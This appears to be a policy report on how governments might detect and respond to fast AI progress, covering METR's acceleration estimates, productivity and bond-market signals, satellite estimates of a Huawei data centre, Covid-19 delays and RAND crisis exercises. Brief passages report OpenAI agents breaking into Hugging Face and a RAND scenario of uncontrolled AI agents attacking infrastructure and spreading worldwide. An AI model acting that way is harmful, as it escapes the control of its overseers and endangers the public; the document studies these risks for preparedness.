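Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of this. According to Lorica, METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

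When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

A government that tested only released models could have missed the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

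Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. A model reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's main estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the factor is above or below two.

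### How long a change of pace takes to show

Outsiders who have only test results must wait for the trend in those results to change, which can take a long time. In an invented example, a capability that has doubled every 7 months for years starts to double every 4 months. Testers measure it on the day of the change and once a month afterwards. Each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, so a true value of 10 could easily be measured as 7 or 14.

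The old rate is 1/7, or 0.143, doublings a month, and the new one is 1/4, or 0.25. The difference is 0.107. If the testers fit a straight line to n monthly measurements, the uncertainty in its slope is:

standard error = 0.5 ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)

By a common rule of thumb, a difference of two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. With 10 measurements, two standard errors come to 0.110, slightly more than the difference between the new slope and the old one. With 11 they come to 0.095, which is less than the difference, so the new slope can be distinguished from the old one. By then ten months have passed and the capability has grown 5.7-fold, instead of the 2.7-fold expected on the old trend.

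| Measurements (invented figures) | Number needed | Months after the change | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, error of a quarter of a doubling | 7 | 6 | 2.8× |
| Monthly, error of half a doubling | 11 | 10 | 5.7× |
| Every two months, error of half a doubling | 7 | 12 | 8× |
| Monthly, error of a whole doubling | 17 | 16 | 16× |

METR's uncertainty about the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the uncertainty in the bottom row. Even these delays are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the testers knew the old trend exactly and knew when to start counting. Bad luck can also hide the change. After 11 measurements, the testers have only about a 60 percent chance of seeing a difference of two standard errors. They need 15 measurements for the chance to exceed 90 percent, and by then the capability has grown elevenfold.

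The rates in the example are close to real ones. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent figure at about three and a half months but warns that METR's choice of tasks could have produced the change. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, using data that ran to November 2025, 19 months after the change.

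A government could take inexpensive precautions before results differ from the old trend by two standard errors, but the early evidence is weak. After five months, a result exactly on the new trend would be only about 1.5 times as likely if the trend had changed as if it had not. Measures of how much AI research is automated could give earlier warning, because AI has to take on the research before that work can lead to better models.

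### RAND's triggers

This is the reasoning behind the main trigger in the RAND study. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plans that assume AGI is far off. They do not say how to measure that share, and whether the trigger has been met depends heavily on the measure. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added, so by that measure the company had already passed the trigger. In August it was about halfway to the trigger by the share of work that Claude led, and nowhere near it if only decisions about research directions count.

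If Anthropic's figure for the share of work that AI leads kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass half around February 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over, but it may well be harder.

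The trigger could also come too late. If research tasks were simply done one after another, and AI had led 26 percent of the work and done it instantly, research would have gone at most 35 percent faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much higher, perhaps because AI also helps with the work that people lead. If that estimate is roughly right, the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled well before AI led half of the research. A better trigger might combine the share of work that is automated with an estimate of the pace of progress, and would have to specify in advance who measures each.

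Sarma and colleagues' other trigger is the first time an AI completes a multiweek software project on its own. Anthropic thinks AI could be capable of tasks lasting weeks in 2027. It is difficult to establish when that has happened, because METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure.

The companies are best placed to track all this, but Sarma and colleagues expect each to be reluctant to share its figures first, because competitors and regulators would see them. They propose a standard format for the figures and an agreement to share them. OpenAI goes further, saying governments should require companies to track their progress publicly.

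### How much time would follow

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65 percent, according to Digg. The same month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median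 date for full automation was 2040.

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A minimal form of AGI could arrive in 2027, as Legg thinks likely, and full automation could still take until 2040. Christiano forecasts a loss of human control, which might never happen even if AI becomes as capable as Patel expects. But Patel and Erdil seem to disagree about how quickly AI will outdo human experts.

One crux is whether AI's success at problems with checkable answers will carry over to the rest of research. Patel changed position largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. Choosing which experiment should get a month of computing time is harder to check, because researchers don't learn whether they chose well until much later, if at all.

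Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving at such choices. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made an unhelpful choice, and had several models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though the test covered only the next step in a session, not which problems to study.

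The other main question is whether something will slow the loop down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Experts have recently underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously, although one underestimate does not show that the acceleration will continue.

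The unprepared government in the opening example needed 21 months to respond. If it began in December 2026, it would finish in September 2028. That is a few months before AI would match the best AI researchers on Patel's forecast, but probably after Legg's minimal AGI had arrived. Erdil's median forecast would leave it more than a decade. A government that found Erdil more convincing would still have good reason to start preparing now, because even a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI before 2029 would justify any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

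The companies could also give governments more time by slowing down. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

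## What can be seen from outside: the economy, markets and data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which figures about automated research to publish, and a foreign developer may publish none. Without any company's cooperation, a government can still collect some evidence from economic statistics, financial markets, and the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Sarma and colleagues think outsiders inferring how much AI research is automated from these kinds of indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than companies that monitor it themselves. The signals also differ a lot in how late they come and how wrong they can be.

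### Output and productivity

If AI lets people produce more in the same time, it should eventually raise labour productivity (output per hour worked). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates this by dividing businesses' inflation-adjusted output by the hours worked to produce it. Both numbers come partly from surveys, and the bureau revises its estimates as fuller data arrive.

The bureau published its first productivity figure for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, which is about 0.9 percent in the quarter. In manufacturing the annual rate was only 0.3 percent.

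One quarter's productivity figure is not very reliable. In September Newsroom America reported growth of 1.4 percent for the second quarter. Two months later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gave 2.1 percent for the same quarter, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics had apparently raised its estimate by half. Growth over a full year is steadier. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 as 2.1 percent, which is about the average since the late 1940s.

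Even a severe recession can take a long time to confirm. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation whose committee dates US recessions, announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had already collapsed in September 2008. The committee waits to avoid having to change a date later, and Congress had passed tax rebates in February 2008 without waiting for its announcement. But the government's early statistics also understated the downturn. Its first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, and later revisions put the figure above 8 percent.

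A moderate effect of AI on productivity could stay hidden for longer than that recession did. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, and that one quarter's figure typically differs from the underlying rate by 3 percentage points. Averaging n quarters cuts the standard error to 3 ÷ √n points, so the 2-point rise reaches two standard errors only after nine quarters. Adding five weeks for publication makes the delay about two years and four months. A jump to 30 percent growth would be obvious from a single quarter, but by then the transformation would be well under way.

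In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looks for earlier signs. He models an economy that uses labour, which grows slowly, and information capital such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If computers can easily replace workers, businesses rely on them more and more. Because the economy also produces the computers, growth then leads to more computers, which lead to faster growth. If computers are poor substitutes for workers, the shortage of labour holds growth back. Nordhaus counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity and tests for six signs that one is coming.

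| Sign | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace workers | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, but the singularity is about a century away on this trend |
| The stock of capital is growing faster than output | No |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, but the singularity is more than a century away on this trend |
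| Productivity is rising quickly in industries that use computers, which would suggest that statistics understate progress in computing | No |

Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT. The newest figures show productivity growth of 2.1 percent over a year, which is ordinary and does not clearly change the second result. Nordhaus also notes that faster growth could have other causes. Information capital may now be growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. This differs somewhat from Nordhaus's measure, which is a share of the total capital stock, and it covers what companies spend on AI, not what they get from it.

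The century-long estimates deserve less weight than the tests because the estimates extend past trends at a steady rate. In one of Nordhaus's own simulations, growth looks fairly normal for decades, then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Slow change in the early data therefore doesn't rule out a later explosion in growth.

### Interest rates and share prices

Investors care about the future, so they might react to the prospect of transformative AI years before it affects output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that governments and forecasters should watch long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. If people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest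 version of the theory:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (γ × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, γ of 1 and expected growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If investors came to expect 5 percent growth, the rate would rise to 6 percent. A 3 percent yearly risk of extinction would have the same effect, so a government that saw the rate double could not tell whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe.

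Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and long-term inflation forecasts from 89 countries and found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real interest rates. When they first made the argument, on an online forum, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. People who expect AI to produce a treatment for ageing might save more today to afford it, which would push interest rates down.

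*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. This looks like what Chow and colleagues predicted, so Christensen and Rudebusch checked whether the rise had come when investors received news about AI. They added up the changes in the natural rate over the three days around each major model release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the measure. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rise a puzzle.

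*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar fall in yields on long-term US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Good news about AI progress therefore seems to have lowered interest rates, whereas the simple theory predicts that rates rise when investors expect AI to bring rapid growth.

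Several explanations fit. Investors may have come to expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or to think extreme outcomes such as extinction less likely. AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they earn, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. In *Pricing Transformative AI* in 2025, Andrews and Farboodi favoured the first two explanations, but in their July 2026 version they conclude that the data cannot distinguish these from the others. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* also cites *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields fell around releases of closed models, whose developers keep them private, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

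Central bankers also disagree about which way AI will move interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing the demand for investment. Kevin Warsh, its chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would let the Federal Reserve keep real rates lower for some time. Bond markets react within days of a release, and sometimes apparently before it, but an official can't use interest rates as an indicator without knowing whether transformative AI should make them rise or fall. The event studies better support a weaker claim, that investors think AI could matter well beyond technology companies.

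Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises companies' future profits, but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction lowers share prices. A company's shares can also fall because a competitor has built something better.

On 5 November 2026, the day the bureau published its 3.6 percent productivity figure, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. The Next Web reported that this left it about 12 percent below its October record. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the construction of data centres. These worries were about whether AI companies would make money, and are little guide to what the models can do. Anthropic introduced Claude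 Fable 5.2 the same month. An official who used share prices to gauge AI's abilities would have wrongly concluded that progress was faltering.

### Estimating a foreign programme from its buildings

A government can photograph a foreign company's data centres, even though it can't subpoena the company or send testers to its offices. This evidence can come early, because developers need chips and buildings before they can train a large model. Epoch AI's study of a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn. Cottier and Bye (2026) describe the method in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

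1. Measure the cooling. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Other buildings on the site looked nearly identical but had far fewer cooling towers, so Epoch left them out.
2. Work out which buildings are running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. In another, water vapour seemed to be rising from a tower. Epoch concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.
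3. Estimate which chips are inside. Epoch assumed that Huawei installed chips about four months after selling them, and used its sales over time to estimate that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. Convert the total to a common unit. One 910C does roughly 0.76 times as much computing as Nvidia's H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

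Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the main stages.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans moving on the first building | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans moving on a second building, with cars parked outside | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans moving on a third building | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Local government announced in September that a fourth had passed a completion check | 104,000 |
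| February 2028 (forecast) | A fifth was under construction in August 2026 | 141,000 |

The first building began operating 20 months after land clearing began, so someone watching the site would have had well over a year's notice. Epoch published its estimate on 6 November, 11 weeks after the latest images, which is a short delay by the standards of economic statistics.

Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the site's present capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The top of that range matches Epoch's central forecast for 2028, so the site could already be as large as Epoch expects it to be more than a year from now. Part of the uncertainty arises because outside observers cannot see how fast the cooling fans turn. TechSpot reports that this alone can change an estimate of a data centre's capacity by a factor of two.

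An imprecise estimate can still be useful. In January 2026, satellite images suggested that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had only 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the true figure had been twice that estimate, it would still have been below a gigawatt.

The more serious weakness is the sites nobody has studied. In September 2026 Epoch's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because the largest tenant doesn't file the accounts that US-listed companies do and most primary sources are in Chinese.

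Estimates of chip production can help show how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, its output of computing power in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This limits how much a secret site could do with Huawei's chips, but a Chinese developer could also use smuggled Nvidia chips or rent computers abroad.

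Photographs of a data centre's roof cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Huawei's documents indicate that servers at Horinger are suited both to training large models and to running them for customers, and a building gives off heat during both. Developers often don't disclose their hardware either, and Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of what was used for at least 40 percent of leading models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs rules requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers, and expresses the hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate of China's total computing power.

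In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track who controls AI's main inputs, including computing power. They wanted governments to own the core of this work, partly so that officials would learn to interpret the data. The Horinger estimate used commercial images and public documents, so most governments could afford to make a similar one.

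### What DeepSeek showed about judging by hardware

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said it had trained on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. In theory, a site with Horinger's capacity could do that much computing in about a day and a half.

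The 2.8 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so they understate what the model needed. They still show why counting chips can mislead. The US had restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022, so someone judging Chinese AI by its hardware would have expected a model like R1 to arrive later. The Washington Times (2025) reports that R1 caught OpenAI by surprise.

In late December 2024, DeepSeek published V3 and figures showing that its training run had been cheap. Nvidia's shares fell sharply only a month later, on 27 January, when the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. This was another case of share prices dropping on evidence that AI had improved, because investors thought developers might need fewer chips.

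Before 1949, American analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb programme because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. Analysts could make a similar mistake about a country's AI programme if they reason from a shortage of chips. Barnett's estimates of how quickly training methods improve imply that a developer with a fourteenth of a rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in about 8 to 29 months through better methods alone. Hardware estimates are therefore better for judging how many copies of a model a country could run, or how much computing power it could use for experiments, than for ruling out that the country has a model with a particular ability.

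In July 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times that the US intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. The newspaper described preventing technological surprise as key to the agency's preparations for advanced AI. Ellis said AGI could be "a true game changer" but that it was "still unclear" when it might arrive. He said the agency was looking broadly at different approaches to AGI, without giving details. That breadth makes sense, because China is also investing in brain-computer interfaces and in AI for robots, and counting data-centre chips would reveal little about either.

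### Whether slow adoption leaves time to notice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about surprise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. After a better method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, for good reason. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital.

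If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have years of evidence from workplaces, courts and hospitals before AI transforms the economy. Productivity figures for 2026 are ordinary, which fits their view. It also fits the view that AI is about to have large effects, since both views predict little change at first. But the figures are evidence against the prediction that the models of 2025 would have transformed the economy by now.

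The usual reply is that some effects of AI don't depend on wide adoption. One malicious user could break into banks with a capable enough model, and a developer could speed up AI research with a model that nobody else uses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during the quarter that the 3.6 percent figure covers, but economists couldn't detect the break-in from that figure. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, models could also become much more capable before most businesses have adopted the previous ones.

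Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI too. Programmers already use automated tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and spam filters stop many fraudulent emails whoever wrote them. They would rather strengthen such defences than rely on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Their argument is strong where defenders get the new tools first and can act quickly. But a hospital that takes months to install a software update would need to hear about a new hacking ability months before attackers had it, and neither productivity figures nor share prices would give that warning.

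## What officials do once they are warned

A government that hears early about a dangerous AI model still has to decide what to do, and officials may take weeks to act on a warning even if they believe it. In early 2020, nearly every government received the same warning about a new virus on the same day, and most did little until March.

### The alarm of 30 January 2020

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert. Countries outside China had found only 98 cases. The WHO's emergency committee thought it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated patients and traced their contacts. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), an international review of the response, found that only a minority of countries began a comprehensive effort, and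 called February 2020 "a lost month".

The panel thinks the WHO was also slow. Its committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend raising the alarm, although the panel believes the outbreak probably met the criteria by then. This delayed the alarm by about a week, whereas many governments took more than a month to act once it was raised.

Many governments waited to respond to COVID-19 until cases were widespread at home, hospitals began to fill, or the WHO used the word "pandemic". It did so on 11 March 2020, when 118,000 cases had been reported in 114 countries. The word had no legal force, since the WHO's rules on health emergencies did not use it. Governments may have responded more to the word than to the WHO's earlier formal alarm, but the virus was also spreading quickly by then, so it is hard to say how much the word mattered.

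The alarm of 30 January was not a perfectly clear instruction either. The accompanying advice recommended no travel restrictions, and the panel found that the WHO's rules emphasised what countries should not do more than what they should do.

The WHO's members have since added a higher level of alert. Amendments adopted in June 2024 allow the WHO to declare a "pandemic emergency" (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*). The new level took effect on 19 September 2025, though the United States rejected the amendments and is not bound by them, according to the South Centre (2025). It may prevent a repeat of the confusion over the word "pandemic". But MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists a threat to the capacity of health systems among the conditions for declaring one, and governments that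 take the older alert less seriously because it is no longer the highest could again wait until hospitals are under strain.

### Why governments waited

The Independent Panel gives two reasons for the lost month. Most countries did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond. They were also unsure how bad the virus would be, so "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than action.

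Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, from the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, calls February 2020 a lost month. The four governments of the United Kingdom knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 percent of the population, but they did not know how far it had already spread because they had little capacity to test for it. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* adds that the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was.

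Governments were less able to plead ignorance that autumn, because scientists had predicted a second wave, testing had improved and cases were visibly rising. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not impose a two-week lockdown until 23 October. The inquiry judged that England also acted too late. Scotland responded quickly with strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Better information was evidently not enough, which fits Betts and Dahl's view that a correct warning also needs a receptive decision-maker.

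Waiting for better evidence is especially damaging when the harm is growing exponentially. If infections doubled every four days (a hypothetical rate), a government that waited a week for better data would face more than three times as many infections. The inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier in March 2020 would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. Ministers most wanted to avoid a lockdown, but the inquiry thinks that earlier, milder restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary.

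Officials were also reluctant to act first. According to the BBC, the inquiry found that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon its policy of containing the virus, and preferred to wait for the WHO. A government that looks to others for signs of alarm may find that they are doing the same, much like the students in the smoke-filled room.

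Countries that responded early to Covid-19 had often been through a similar outbreak. SARS, a related disease, had led several Asian governments to set up clear chains of command and new central health agencies after 2003, and they adapted these arrangements to Covid-19. They took precautions before they understood the new virus, to gain time, and learned from Wuhan in the meantime. Britain, by contrast, had no plan for imposing or ending a lockdown. No government has been through an AI equivalent of SARS, so some have tried to rehearse one.

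### RAND's crisis exercises

The research organisation RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players usually take the parts of the US president's most senior national security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what it means and recommend a response. In a second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again.

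*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. In the scenario, 26 people are dead in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Part China would play |
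|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member of the coalition |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

The players saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world. A government that had spent the week preparing to fight China would then have needed its cooperation. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance for such an emergency.

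Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. These "no-regret" options, as the players called them, included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and cutting off data centres that might be compromised. Even these raised practical problems. Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines, but they did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down.

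*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis that is less violent but harder to interpret. US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for government support.

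Across six runs, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those more worried about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Two officials could therefore both believe the company's announcement and still give the president opposite advice. If they had agreed on a definition of AGI beforehand, they would at least know whether their disagreement was about the facts or what the term meant.

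*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a third scenario, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. They disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made it worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Earlier warning would only have given them more time to settle these questions.

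RAND's European arm used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and publicly backed its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

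The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, and afterwards asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. They could not test FlowGPT independently, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so whatever influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use.

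With a threshold, the officials would have avoided the first of these arguments. Someone would still have had to show that the attacks had crossed it, and the officials would still have had to decide what to do about a company they had backed. Sarma and colleagues' idea of a trigger that starts a review fits this case well, because the officials' first difficulty was agreeing that they had something to decide.

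### How far to trust the exercises

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. Girven, who works on the programme, writes that its goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and there are good reasons not to treat the results as predictions.

RAND chose the participants partly for their knowledge of AI or interest in it. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and only the last run consisted entirely of current or former officials. The average minister probably knows less about AI than they did and would need more persuading.

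Nothing real was at stake either. A player who recommends cutting off part of the power grid will not have to face the people left without electricity. In February 2020, governments hesitated in large part because of the downsides of acting, and an exercise mostly removes those.

The scenarios also alert players to the crisis. The Robot Insurgency players arrive at an emergency meeting after 26 deaths, so somebody has already noticed the threat, taken it seriously and assembled the president's top advisers. Governments took weeks to reach that stage with Covid-19 in early 2020. The European officials debated whether they faced a crisis even though they had come to take part in a crisis exercise, and a real cabinet with other business on its agenda would probably take longer to decide.

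The exercises are better evidence of what governments lack than of how they would act. Players in different countries and scenarios kept finding that they could not check technical claims about AI themselves and had no plan ready. These results are not fully independent, because RAND designed all the scenarios and used much the same format each time, but a missing plan is easy to confirm outside the exercise. Governments' decisions about Claude Mythos in 2026 are a better guide to what they would actually do.

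### Whether a slow approach to AGI is safer

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays on competition between states, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether slower progress in AI would help officials by giving them more time to understand a threat. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which Kreps calls the "pre-AGI zone". The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge one another.

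The argument builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened. A country that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack will assume it is for attack and respond in kind. It may even strike before the rival gets stronger. Kreps compares the pre-AGI zone to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to assess than missiles because outsiders can't count it. Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would calm later crises by helping leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

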